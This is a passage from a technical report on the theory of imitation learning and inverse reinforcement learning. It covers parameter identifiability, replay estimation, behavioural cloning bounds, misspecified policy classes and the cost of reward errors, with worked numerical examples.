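Swamy and colleagues give an example in which the stronger oracle cannot exist. The state is a vector with d coordinates, but the expert visits only two states, (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0). From a few examples, a learner can find the sign of the first coordinate of θ* and predict perfectly. The other d − 1 coordinates never affect an action, so no learner can estimate them.

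Every such example gives a lower bound on the parameter error (own derivation). If two parameters θ and θ′ give the same action in every state that the expert visits, they produce the same demonstrations. Suppose that, whichever of the two is the true parameter, the learner's estimate is within E of it with probability above one half. Then, with positive probability, the same estimate is within E of both θ and θ′. By the triangle inequality, E must be at least ‖θ − θ′‖/2, however large n is.

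The free scale of linear scores is the simplest instance, and fixing the length of θ removes it. Redundant features are harder to handle. If one feature records distance in miles and another in kilometres, only a combination of their weights affects the scores. A feature that has the same value for every action shifts all the scores equally, so its weight has no effect on the policy. Fixing the length of θ does not determine these weights, and it can distort the others, because a large weight on an irrelevant feature forces the relevant weights to be smaller. One can drop the redundant features, or measure error only in the directions that change the policy.

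Neural networks have this problem even when no input is redundant (own construction). Let the score for some action be

v₁ max(0, s − b₁) + v₂ max(0, s − b₂) − 0.1,

and let the only alternative score zero. With (b₁, v₁, b₂, v₂) = (0.2, 1, 0.6, −3), the expert takes the action when s is between 0.3 and 0.75. Exchanging the two hidden units gives (0.6, −3, 0.2, 1), which produces exactly the same score in every state. The two parameter vectors are 5.7 apart and have the same length, so fixing the length does not distinguish them. By the argument above, no oracle for this class can guarantee an error below 2.8.

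A layer's ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output. Because these units are rectified, the output also stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and offset are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weight is divided by that number. Raw distance between the parameters of two networks is therefore a very poor measure of whether their policies differ.

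The natural remedy is to merge equivalent parameters and measure the distance from θ̂ to the nearest parameter with the same scores as θ*. A learner who only wants to imitate the expert loses nothing by this, because the merged parameters all describe the same policy. Proving that the conversion works for neural networks would still require a lower bound on w(x) for the merged distance.

Merging also does not justify ignoring gaps in the data. The two orderings of the hidden units can be merged because they agree in every possible state. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 agree on the engines the mechanic saw, but they lead to opposite decisions for an engine with a wear of 0.5.

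### Certifying actions instead of parameters

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, study a deterministic expert with linear scores without assuming that anyone can recover θ*. For behavioural cloning, an ordinary classification guarantee is enough. With N demonstrations of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner loses a return of at most order

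H² (d + log(1/δ)) log N / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the same θ* applies at every step, H replaces H². The proof treats each whole trajectory as one example, whose label is the full sequence of actions. A trajectory without a mistake costs nothing and any other costs at most H, so the loss is at most H times the probability of making at least one mistake. For episodes of 100 steps, sharing the parameter makes the bound 100 times smaller.

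Rajaraman and colleagues also ask in which states a learner can be certain of the expert's action. Each demonstrated action gives an inequality that θ* must satisfy, and together the inequalities confine θ* to a cone. If every parameter in the cone picks the same action in a new state, the expert must pick it too. For two actions, they reverse the sign of every recorded state in which the expert took the second action and leave the other recorded states unchanged. The expert's action is then certain exactly when the new state is a sum of the resulting vectors with non-negative weights, or the negative of such a sum.

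For states uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, the probability of meeting an uncertain state is of order d^(3/2)/N, ignoring factors of log d. The classification error when predicting the action is only about d/N, so uncertain states are more common than prediction errors by a factor of about √d.

This factor comes from the stronger oracle (own derivation). If θ̂ is within E of θ* and s has length 1, the scores θ̂ · s and θ* · s differ by at most E, so the predicted action is certain to be right unless θ̂ · s is within E of zero. In high dimensions, a random point on the sphere falls in that band with probability about 0.8 × √d × E. The angle argument makes E of order d/N, so the uncertain states have probability of order d^(3/2)/N. Trusting every prediction outside the band therefore does as well as the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors.

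Rajaraman and colleagues use the certain states to generate artificial expert trajectories when the learner also knows the environment's dynamics and the reward is linear in the features. The expected loss is then at most of order H^(3/2) √(du/N), where u is the average probability of an uncertain state. They conjecture that the d^(3/2)/N rate for u holds beyond uniform states and two actions, which would make the loss of order H^(3/2) d^(5/4)/N.

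The cone also gives a bound on parameter error that requires no assumption about densities. If the expert's scores are linear, θ* lies in the cone, so the error of any estimate chosen from the cone is at most the largest distance between two unit vectors in it. For the mechanic, the cone becomes an interval. If the most worn engine kept had a wear of 0.39 and the least worn engine replaced had 0.61, the midpoint is at most 0.11 from the true threshold (own calculation). If the interval stops shrinking as demonstrations accumulate, that is a sign that the expert does not visit states inside it.

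### Which other classes allow the conversion?

Swamy and colleagues ask for which classification problems the best parameter error matches the best classification error, up to problem-dependent constants. They answer this only for linear scores under their density condition. They call it a significant open question whether their method can work with an ordinary oracle. If it can, imitation would not require converting classification error to parameter error.

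In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), the learner can ask what the expert would do in states the learner reaches. The learner needs a model that can represent the expert's value function, but not one that can represent the expert's policy. This may avoid having to estimate policy parameters, but the expert must remain available to answer queries.

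## How Lipschitz and margin conditions turn parameter error into a bound on lost return

Parameter error affects return as well as prediction. Swamy and colleagues show that a learner with the stronger oracle and a simulator of the environment can have a smaller worst-case imitation gap than behavioural cloning or moment matching. Their expert is deterministic, episodes last H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a learner's return can fall at most H below the expert's.

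### How much cloning and moment matching can lose

In cloning, a single mistake can ruin the rest of an episode. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states, averaged over steps. The probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is then at most Hε, and each such episode loses at most H in return, so the imitation gap is at most H²ε. If the learner stores one action for every state and step, ε is of order |S|/n, which is roughly the probability of reaching a state that no demonstration visited at that step.

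An environment with a trap shows that the gap can grow as H². In every ordinary state, one action earns 1 and leads to a random ordinary state. Any other action leads to the trap, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. The expert always takes the good action. A clone copies that action in familiar states but guesses in the others. With two actions, 100 steps and a 0.001 probability of an unfamiliar state at each step, guessing loses about 2.5 in return on average (own calculation), and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the loss. A moment-matching learner with known dynamics avoids the trap, because the demonstrations never enter it.

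Moment matching treats the visit frequencies in the demonstrations as exact, although they contain sampling noise. Its gap in return is at most of order H√(|S|/n), and Swamy and colleagues construct an example where it is of order H/√n.

The example has a good state and a bad state. The agent starts in the bad state with probability 1/√n and in the good state otherwise. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, but an agent that starts in the bad state could also choose to stay there. From the second step onwards, the agent stays where it is and earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one.

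By chance, more than half of the demonstrations may end up in the bad state. A matching learner can reproduce this excess by staying in the bad state at the first step, which the expert never does. Staying creates a mismatch at that step but reduces the mismatch at all later steps. With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner always stays if at least 50.5 per cent of the demonstrations end up in the bad state. That happens about one time in six, and the learner then loses about 0.5 (own calculation). A clone avoids this mistake because about 100 demonstrations start in the bad state and show what the expert does there.

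Swamy and colleagues point out that running both methods and keeping the better policy still leaves a larger gap than the best possible method if a coin toss decides which of the two environments the learner faces.

### Replaying the clone where it is reliable

Replay estimation uses the simulator to reduce the noise in the expert's visit frequencies. Rajaraman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for environments with few states, and Swamy and colleagues extended it to function approximation.

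The learner splits the demonstrations in two and trains a clone on the first half. It then gives each state s at each step t a trust weight M(s, t) between 0 and 1, which should be high where the clone probably agrees with the expert. Next, it runs the clone many times in the simulator. For every candidate reward function f, it estimates the expert's average reward at step t as

(average of P × f over the simulated episodes) + (average of (1 − P) × f over the second half of the demonstrations),

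where P is the product of the trust weights of the states visited so far in the episode. Finally, the learner looks for a policy whose average rewards match these estimates.

The product is necessary because a simulated agent may reach a familiar state through a mistake that the expert would never have made. If the weights are all 0 or 1, P drops to zero at the first untrusted state and stays there. The real demonstrations then supply the estimate for the rest of the episode. They are noisier than the simulated episodes, but they show what the expert did.

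In the example with the good and bad states, the clone is right everywhere, so every weight can be 1. With a million simulated episodes, the standard error of the estimated share ending in the bad state is 0.0005, compared with 0.005 for the 10,000 demonstrations (own calculation). The accidental excess and the reason it gave to stay in the bad state therefore almost disappear.

### The two sources of error

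Theorem 2 of Swamy and colleagues bounds the imitation gap for any choice of trust weights. Let F be the largest number of candidate reward functions at any step, and let log F stand for log(FH/δ) in the formulas below. With unlimited simulation and probability at least 1 − 3δ, the gap is at most a constant times

L₁ + L₂ + log F/n, where L₁ = H²c and L₂ = H^(3/2) √(u log F/n).

Here c is the average, over the expert's states, of M(s, t) times the total variation distance between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities. For deterministic policies, this distance is 1 where the two policies disagree and 0 elsewhere. The untrusted share u is the average of 1 − M(s, t) over the same states. Trusting the clone everywhere makes L₂ zero and leaves the cloning error in L₁, while trusting it nowhere makes L₁ zero and is ordinary moment matching.

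The imitation gap is at most twice the largest error in the estimated total reward for any candidate, because the expert's policy matches the estimates to within that error and the chosen policy matches them at least as well. The proof therefore only has to bound the errors in the two averages.

Differences between the clone and the expert bias the simulated average. A difference at one step can affect the reward at every later step, so replacing the expert with the clone one step at a time gives the H² in L₁.

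The error in the second average is sampling error. A demonstration contributes to this average at a given step only if it has already passed an untrusted state, which happens with probability at most Hu. Each contribution is between 0 and 1 and usually zero, so its variance is small, and Bernstein's inequality gives an error of order √(Hu log F/n) at each step. Summing over the H steps gives L₂. The proof also leaves a remainder of order H log F/n, which the theorem states without the H.

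The probability of passing an untrusted state is at most 1, so the same proof bounds this part of the error by order H√(log F/n), the rate for moment matching (own observation). If L₁ is zero, replay estimation is therefore at most a constant factor worse than moment matching.

With only N simulated episodes, the bound gains a term of order H√(log F/N) + H log F/N. For H = 100 and log F = 10, reducing the first part to 0.1 takes ten million episodes (own calculation). Running that many takes little compute in a simple simulator but a lot in a slow one.

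### From parameter error to trusted states

We still have to choose trust weights that make L₁ zero and u small. The expert takes the action with the highest score f_θ*(s, a), and the stronger oracle supplies an estimate θ̂ within E of θ*. Theorem 3 of Swamy and colleagues adds two conditions to this guarantee.

The Lipschitz condition states that moving the parameter by a distance x changes every score by at most Lx. It concerns the scores that define the policy, not the reward function. Since the estimate is within E of the truth, every learned score is within LE of the true one:

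|f_θ̂(s, a) − f_θ*(s, a)| ≤ LE for every state s and action a.

This alone does not limit the number of wrong actions, because a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice in every state where two actions are nearly tied.

The learner therefore trusts the clone only where its best action leads every other action by at least 2LE. If a is that action and b is any other, then

f_θ*(s, a) − f_θ*(s, b) ≥ f_θ̂(s, a) − f_θ̂(s, b) − 2LE ≥ 0.

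The error can lower the score of a by at most LE and raise the score of b by at most LE, so a lead of 2LE is enough to keep a from falling behind b. Unless the true scores tie exactly, a is the expert's action. The clone is therefore right in every trusted state, so L₁ is zero.

The untrusted states are those with a learned margin below 2LE, where the margin is the lead of the best action over the second best. The weak margin condition limits how common they are. It requires

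Pr(margin ≥ η) ≥ e^(−μη) for every η up to 1/μ,

where the probability is over the expert's states at a given step. A smaller μ means fewer states near a decision boundary. Setting η = 2LE gives

u ≤ 1 − e^(−2μLE) ≤ 2μLE.

The appendix of the paper has μLE in place of 2μLE, but this changes only a constant. Substituting u into L₂ gives Theorem 3, up to constants and the small remainder:

imitation gap ≤ H^(3/2) √(μLE log F/n).

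If E differs between steps, the bound uses its average. The margin condition has to hold only for the learned parameter, and the proof uses it only at η = 2LE. The learner can therefore count how many states in held-out demonstrations have a margin smaller than 2LE. But computing this threshold requires a value for E, which the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations.

### When replay estimation helps

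Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes neither policy. It multiplies L by 10, but it also multiplies every margin by 10, which divides μ by 10. The product μL stays the same, so rescaling the scores cannot improve the bound. Changing the units of the parameter doesn't affect the bound either, because E is multiplied by some factor and L is divided by the same factor.

Take H = 100, n = 10,000, E = 0.001 and log F = 10, set all constants to 1, and assume that the classification error is also 0.001. A policy can lose at most 100 (own calculation).

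| Method | Guarantee | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | H²E | 10 |
| Moment matching | H √(log F/n) | 3.2 |
| Replay estimation | H^(3/2) √(μLE log F/n) | √(μL) |

The replay bound is below the matching bound when HμLE is below about 1, which here means μL below 10. An episode contains at most 2HμLE untrusted states on average. When this number is small, most episodes contain none, so simulation can replace most of the real data. The simulator contributes little when the number is large, because nearly every episode soon reaches an untrusted state.

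Suppose the mechanic from the previous section inspects 100 engines in an episode. If wear is uniform and the score for replacing an engine is s − θ, then L is 1. A fraction 2η of engines lies within η of the threshold, so the linear condition Pr(margin < η) ≤ μη holds with μ = 2. The learner treats the clone as unreliable on engines within 0.002 of the estimated threshold, which are 0.4 per cent of engines, or an average of 0.4 per episode. The replay value is √2, or about 1.4 (own calculation).

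If no engine has wear between 0.4 and 0.6, the clone can predict perfectly, but no method can guarantee a parameter error below 0.1. The learner must then treat its predictions as unreliable for every engine within 0.2 of its threshold. These make up a quarter of the engines (own calculation), and more demonstrations don't reduce that share. The bound is then no better than the one for moment matching, even if the clone makes no mistakes.

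For linear scores whose features have length at most 1, L is 1. Under the density condition in the previous section, Swamy and colleagues show that μ is at most 2c_max√d. Even with a perfectly uniform density, 25 features give μL = 10, the break-even point in the table (own calculation). When the rewards are also linear, E and log F each contribute a factor of d, and the gap is of order

√(c_max/c_min) × H^(3/2) d^(5/4)/n,

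up to logarithms. More generally, if E has the same rate as the best classification error, D/n for a class of Natarajan dimension D, the gap is of order H^(3/2)√(D log F)/n. According to Swamy and colleagues, no method can improve on H^(3/2)/n in the worst case, even with three states.

### What the other assumptions require

The learner must know the dynamics or have an accurate simulator. In the worst case, errors in the simulator accumulate just as a clone's mistakes do. If the simulator's next-state distribution is wrong by up to q in total variation distance at every step, the state distribution can be wrong by up to tq after t steps, so the total reward can be wrong by order H²q (own derivation). With H = 100 and q = 0.001, that error is of order 10, as large as the cloning bound in the table.

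The expert must also be deterministic. With a softmax expert, the estimated action probabilities are not exactly right in any state, so L₁ is zero only if the learner trusts its estimates in no state. Estimating a probability of 0.8 from 10,000 choices gives a standard error of 0.004. Errors of that size in every state would make L₁ about 40 for H = 100, far above the 3.2 for moment matching (own calculation). Theorem 2 still holds for such an expert, but the Lipschitz and margin conditions no longer remove the first term of its bound.

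Finally, the true reward must belong to the class that the learner matches. If the nearest member of the class differs from it by up to ξ at each step, the bound grows by up to 2Hξ, which is 2 for H = 100 and ξ = 0.01 (own calculation). A larger class makes such an error less likely and loosens the bound only modestly, because the bound depends on F only through its logarithm. For infinite classes, Swamy and colleagues replace F with the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within 1/(nH).

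### Scores that are less smooth

The scores may be more sensitive to the parameter than the Lipschitz condition allows. A Hölder condition with an exponent α between 0 and 1 is weaker and states that

|f_θ(s, a) − f_θ′(s, a)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖^α.

The derivation still works if E^α replaces E (own derivation). A learned margin of 2LE^α guarantees the expert's action, the untrusted share is at most 2μLE^α, and the imitation gap is of order

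H^(3/2) √(μLE^α log F/n).

If E is of order 1/n, the gap falls as n^(−(1+α)/2). The rate is 1/n for α = 1 and n^(−3/4) for α = 1/2, and it approaches moment matching's n^(−1/2) as α goes to zero. In the numerical example, α = 1/2 raises the replay value from √(μL) to 5.6√(μL), so replay beats moment matching only if μL is below about 0.32.

Swamy and colleagues weaken the margin condition in a similar way. Their Theorem 8 allows a fraction (μη)^κ of states to have a margin below η, with κ > 0 (their α). The gap is then of order H^(3/2) √((μLE)^κ log F/n). With both changes, E has exponent ακ under the square root (own derivation).

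Both exponents depend on the score used to represent the policy, as well as on the policy itself. If we replace the mechanic's score s − θ with its square root, keeping the sign, every decision stays the same. The Hölder exponent falls to 1/2, and κ rises to 2 because small margins become rarer. Their product is still 1, so the rate does not change (own calculation).

A high κ can also come with a larger E. When the density of wear falls linearly to zero at the threshold, few engines have small margins and κ is 2, but E shrinks only as 1/√n. The untrusted share is of order E², or 1/n, the same as for uniform wear (own calculation). With so few engines near the threshold, its exact location is harder to estimate but affects fewer decisions.

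### Tests on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested replay estimation on walking and hopping robots in the PyBullet simulator. Episodes lasted about 1,000 steps, and the learner had at most 20 demonstrations and 100 simulated runs of the clone. They could not use the rule based on a margin of 2LE because the actions were continuous and E was unknown.

They replaced it with weights that fall smoothly as the clone's uncertainty rises, and compared four measures of uncertainty:

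| Measure of uncertainty | Needs new answers from the expert? |
|---|---|
| Distance between the clone's action and the expert's | Yes |
| Distance between the clone and a second network trained to copy it | No |
| Variance among several clones trained from different starting points | No |
| Largest disagreement between any two of those clones | No |

The first measure served as an ideal for comparison. The largest disagreement tracked it best, while the variance made many simulated runs seem more reliable than they were. For numerical stability, the weights used the average uncertainty up to the current step instead of the product P.

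With 12 demonstrations of the walking task, replay estimation nearly matched the expert under all four measures, while moment matching made little progress. This environment was almost deterministic, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that random starting positions alone gave the simulated runs variation to average out. Replay estimation also did better than moment matching when they added noise to the dynamics. After publishing the paper, they tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own method, which reduced the difference in the noisy environments but did not eliminate it. When they slightly disturbed the robot's initial velocity, both replay estimation and moment matching outperformed cloning.

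The experiments support smoothing the expert's visit frequencies, but they do not test Theorem 3, because several clones can agree on the same wrong action, whereas a margin of 2LE rules out a mistake. Both versions also require the user to tune a threshold, which Swamy and colleagues list as an open problem.

### When cloning does not suffer from long episodes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the H² in the cloning bound can be avoided, depending on the scale of the rewards and whether the expert uses the same policy parameters at every step.

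Suppose Π is a finite list of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. The elimination argument from the previous section then applies to whole demonstrations (own derivation), much as Rajaraman and colleagues applied it for linear scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all n demonstrations departs from the expert in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/n of episodes, so the gap in return is at most H log(|Π|/δ)/n. The older analysis uses log(|Π|/δ)/n to bound the error at a single step, then multiplies by H again to cover the episode.

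Foster and colleagues prove a more general version for cloning that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the gap for a deterministic expert is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof counts episodes in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. They behave identically until the first disagreement, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever of them controls the agent. The analysis can therefore count the learner's mistakes whether or not they lead it into unfamiliar states.

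If each of 100 steps has its own policy, chosen from 22,000 candidates, there are 22,000^100 combinations, so log |Π| is 100 times larger than if one policy is used at every step. The next table (own calculation) uses H = 100 and n = 10,000, with constants set to 1. It takes the logarithm of the number of candidates to be 10, either in total or at each step.

| Reward scale | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for each step |
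|---|---|---|
| Total reward between 0 and 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Each step's reward between 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The lower right cell is the cloning bound used earlier, and Theorem 3 covers the same setting. If the expert uses one policy throughout, the cloning bound falls to 0.1, below the 1.4 for replay estimation in the mechanic example. The method in Theorem 3 fits each step separately, so it cannot use shared parameters. Foster and colleagues note that almost all practical work on imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

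Cloning cannot improve further in general. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every method loses return of at least order H/n, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert. Queries help when the policies are separate and mistakes are easy to correct. If a single departure from the expert lowers the return by at most 1, querying the expert in the states the learner reaches can reduce the 10 in the table to about 0.1, ignoring constants and an extra logarithm.

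In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes while keeping the total reward on the same scale. The learner's loss stayed constant for the robot and fell slightly for the game, as the theory predicts for a shared policy.

### Experts who randomise

For a stochastic expert, the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order

√(σ² log |Π|/n) + R log n × log |Π|/n.

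The variance σ² is the sum, over steps, of the average squared difference between the value of the state and the value of the action the expert takes there. It measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return, so it is zero for a deterministic expert. It is never more than R², so in the worst case, with R = H, the gap is of order H√(log |Π|/n), the same rate as for moment matching. A lower bound shows that no method can avoid this dependence on the variance.

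The softmax expert in the two-room example has a variance far below the worst case. If it runs for 100 undiscounted steps with the first of the two rival rewards, shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its variance is about 17, compared with a worst case of 10,000. With n = 10,000 and log |Π| = 10, the two terms are about 0.13 and 0.92, while the worst-case variance would make the first term 3.2 (own calculation).

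Foster and colleagues' analysis also covers inverse reinforcement learning, because it converts any bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions into a bound on lost return. To compute this distance, take the square roots of each trajectory's two probabilities, square their difference, and sum over trajectories. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. It never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound to order d/n when the dynamics are deterministic and the softmax model with d reward weights is correct. The lost return is then at most of order √(σ²d/n), plus a term of order Rd/n up to logarithms. Estimated reward weights can therefore guarantee a bound on lost return without a margin condition.

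### When no candidate matches the expert

The favourable results for cloning assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without this assumption the error can again grow with the episode length H. Even if some policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, likelihood-based cloning can return one with a squared distance of order ε²H, capped at a constant, however many demonstrations are available.

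An example constructed for this report shows why. In ordinary episodes, the expert chooses left or right with equal probability at each step. In one episode out of 10,000, it chooses left with probability 0.9 at each step. The state reveals which kind of episode it is. The policy class contains two policies. The first always chooses left or right with equal probability, so it is wrong only in the rare episodes. The second matches the expert's probability of 0.9 in the rare episodes but chooses left with probability 0.504 in all the others.

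With unlimited data and 100 steps, the first policy's average likelihood loss exceeds the expert's by 0.0037, and the second's exceeds it by 0.0032. Cloning therefore selects the second policy, although it is farther from the expert in squared Hellinger distance (0.0016, compared with 0.0002 for the first). With 1,000 steps, the second policy's distance rises to 0.016, while the first's stays at 0.0002. The likelihood loss adds up the errors at every step of a rare episode, whereas the Hellinger distance counts that episode at most once, however large the errors.

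Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by an approximation factor, which is the squared distance that a method guarantees with unlimited data divided by the squared distance of the best policy in the class. For likelihood-based cloning, the factor is at least of order H even when every policy's probabilities are well behaved, and it can be infinite if some policies rule out actions that the expert takes. A modified likelihood loss achieves a factor of order H up to logarithms, but it requires the expert's action probabilities at each step. These are available from a teacher model but not from recordings of a person.

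No method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can have a factor that grows more slowly than H. An estimator that compares policies on whole trajectories achieves a constant factor, so the demonstrations contain enough information, but it requires solving a computationally impractical min-max problem. For softmax policies with linear scores, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor. With only two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K for any fixed K, but its running time increases with K.

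## What an error in the reward costs, in the same environment and in a new one

People usually recover a reward to plan with it. An error in the reward then reduces return only if it changes the policy that planning produces. The loss is often smaller than the size of the error suggests in the expert's own environment, but it can be much larger in a new one.

### Planning with a slightly wrong reward

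Suppose an estimate r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most ε for every state and action, and episodes last H steps. For any policy π, let J(π) be its expected return under r and Ĵ(π) its expected return under r̂. These two returns differ by at most Hε. If π* is optimal for r and π̂ is optimal for r̂, then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + Hε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + Hε ≤ J(π̂) + 2Hε.

A learner who follows π̂ therefore loses at most 2Hε. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. If the reward class is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameter by a distance x changes the reward by at most Lx everywhere, a parameter error of E causes a loss of at most 2HLE. This Lipschitz condition applies to the reward, not to the scores that define a policy, as in the previous section.

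A single choice between left and right shows that the loss can nearly reach the bound (own calculation). Going left gives a reward of θ and going right gives −θ, so L is 1. If the true θ is 0.099 and the estimate is −0.001, the parameter error is 0.1. Because the estimate is negative, the learner goes right and receives 0.198 less than it would by going left, just below the bound of 0.2. Repeating the choice H times multiplies both the loss and the bound by H.

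If the true θ is 0.3, an error of 0.1 loses no reward, because left is still the best choice under every estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More generally, if the best policy under r̂ beats every other deterministic policy by more than 2Hε under r̂, it is also the best policy under r. A learner who knows ε can check this condition without knowing r.

The bound can also be much too loose. In the two-room example, the reward with V(A) = 0 and the reward with V(A) = 10 differ by up to 10, so at γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 200. But they differ only by potential shaping, so the actual loss is zero. We can therefore tighten the bound by taking ε to be the distance from r to the nearest shaped version of r̂.

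### Softmax policies and the quadratic loss

The learner may instead follow the softmax policy for r̂ and count the entropy bonus as part of the return. In this case, a small error costs much less. Let π_r be the softmax policy for the true reward r. If we average the earlier formula for a trajectory's likelihood loss over the trajectories of any policy π, the luck terms vanish. Including the entropy bonus gives

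regularised return of π = best regularised return − β KL(π, π_r),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectories of π and those of π_r. The learner's loss is therefore exactly β times this divergence.

In their work on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once the estimated weights θ̂ are close enough to the true weights θ, the divergence is within constant factors of

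(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H(θ) (θ̂ − θ)/β,

where H(θ) is the curvature matrix. The same is true of the divergence in the opposite direction and of the squared Hellinger distance. The regularised loss is therefore quadratic in a small parameter error. Since the squared error in the curvature norm shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so does the loss.

Suppose a learner chooses once between an action with reward θ and an action with reward 0, with β = 1. If the true θ is 0 and the learner estimates it as 0.1, it takes the first action with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5. The regularised loss is about 0.00125, while the linear bound is 0.2. Doubling the error to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss, to 0.005 (own calculation).

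The ordinary return, without the entropy bonus, can still change in proportion to the error. If the true θ is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the probability of the better action falls from 0.731 to 0.711 and the ordinary return falls by 0.020, about twenty times the regularised loss of 0.001. Halving the error halves the fall in ordinary return but cuts the regularised loss to about a quarter (own calculation). The expert's policy maximises the sum of reward and entropy bonus, so near that policy a rise in one almost exactly offsets a small fall in the other. An estimate of 1.1 would raise the ordinary return and lower the entropy.

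With linear rewards, the min-max estimator matches the demonstrations' average features unless the limit on the weights prevents it. The learner's ordinary return then equals the average true return of the recorded demonstrations, even though nobody observed those returns, and differs from the expert's expected return only by sampling error, which is of order 1/√n and may be in either direction (own derivation). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly point out that when the reward used to judge the learner belongs to the class, matching features controls the loss without requiring the learner's whole trajectories to resemble the expert's.

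### Good answers without a recovered reward

A learner can achieve a high return even if the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step problems in which a question may have many correct answers. Its main example is training language models on worked solutions. The learner sees m questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and never sees a reward. It knows a finite list R of possible reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, that contains the true one. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

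If the demonstrator is always optimal, their method loses at most order log|R|/m on new questions from the same source. The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones. If the demonstrator itself falls short of the best possible value by Δ, the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator is of order

√(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m.

With 1,000 candidate rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and constants set to 1, this is about 0.0007 for Δ = 0 and about 0.009 for Δ = 0.1 (own calculation).

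Joshi and colleagues show that, when the demonstrator is optimal, this assumption is weaker than the usual one about policies. Given a finite list of policies that includes the demonstrator's, one can define for each policy a reward that equals 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for any other. There are at most as many rewards as policies, so the guarantee still applies. The reverse conversion works less well, because a single reward allows an enormous number of optimal policies, one for every way of choosing among the correct answers.

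For this reason, maximum likelihood can fail. Suppose there are two candidate rewards (own construction). Answers a and b are correct for every question under the first, and a and c under the second. The demonstrator always answers a. One policy that is optimal for the second reward answers a to every question in the data and c to every other question. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. If the first reward is the true reward, this policy is wrong on every new question. A learner that works with the rewards instead of the policies can answer a, which is correct under both.

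A voting rule shows how a learner can make few mistakes without ever being told when it makes one. It is a simple case of the method in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026). Suppose that each reward in R labels answers as correct or incorrect, and give each one a weight of 1/|R|. For each question, the learner chooses the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it. It then sees the demonstrated answer and makes two changes:

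- It deletes every reward that rejects the demonstrated answer.
- It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the deleted weight is at least as large as the added weight, and the total never exceeds 1. The true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M/|R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces.

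Dewasurendra extends this argument to rewards with continuous parameters. The obvious approach is to replace the class with a fine grid of rewards, but small losses below the resolution of the grid then accumulate, and the total grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. Dewasurendra's method combines grids of every resolution in a single vote. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the weight vector has length at most B, and the features of any two available answers are at most K apart, the total loss over any number of questions is at most

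BK × [d(log₂3 + 3) + 3].

For d = 10 and BK = 1, the upper bound on the expected total loss is about 49. After 10,000 independent questions, a random mixture of the policies used so far therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.005 (own calculation). For some classes with d parameters, no method can guarantee an expected total loss below d/2. The upper bound also covers neural-network rewards, with the number of weights in place of d and an extra logarithmic factor. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner's total loss grows by at most a constant times the demonstrator's total loss.

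The general method takes a lot of computation, because the number of grid points can grow exponentially with d. It does not return an estimate of the reward, and the winning answer in a vote may not be optimal for any single reward in the class. Dewasurendra tested an efficient special case on film ratings from ten users. Its average total loss over 256 choices was 3.5, compared with 14.8 for the demonstrated choices and 7.7 for a learner that kept a single estimate of the parameters. But the "true" reward came from a model fitted to the same ratings, so the test checks the algorithm, not the quality of the recommendations.

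*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the learner can act optimally even though it could never use demonstrations to tell any two of the possible rewards apart. If the demonstrator is optimal for every reward in a finite class, the learner needs no demonstrations and can choose an answer that maximises the sum of the rewards. Since some answer maximises every reward at once, any answer that maximises the sum must do so too.

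### The rival rewards in a changed building

These guarantees apply only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the door from room A jams, so that "switch" now leaves the agent in A. Both actions then lead to the same place, so the better one is the one with the higher immediate reward. The table compares the two rival rewards (own calculation).

| | Reward with V(A) = 0 | Reward with V(A) = 10 |
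|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | −0.22 | 0.78 |
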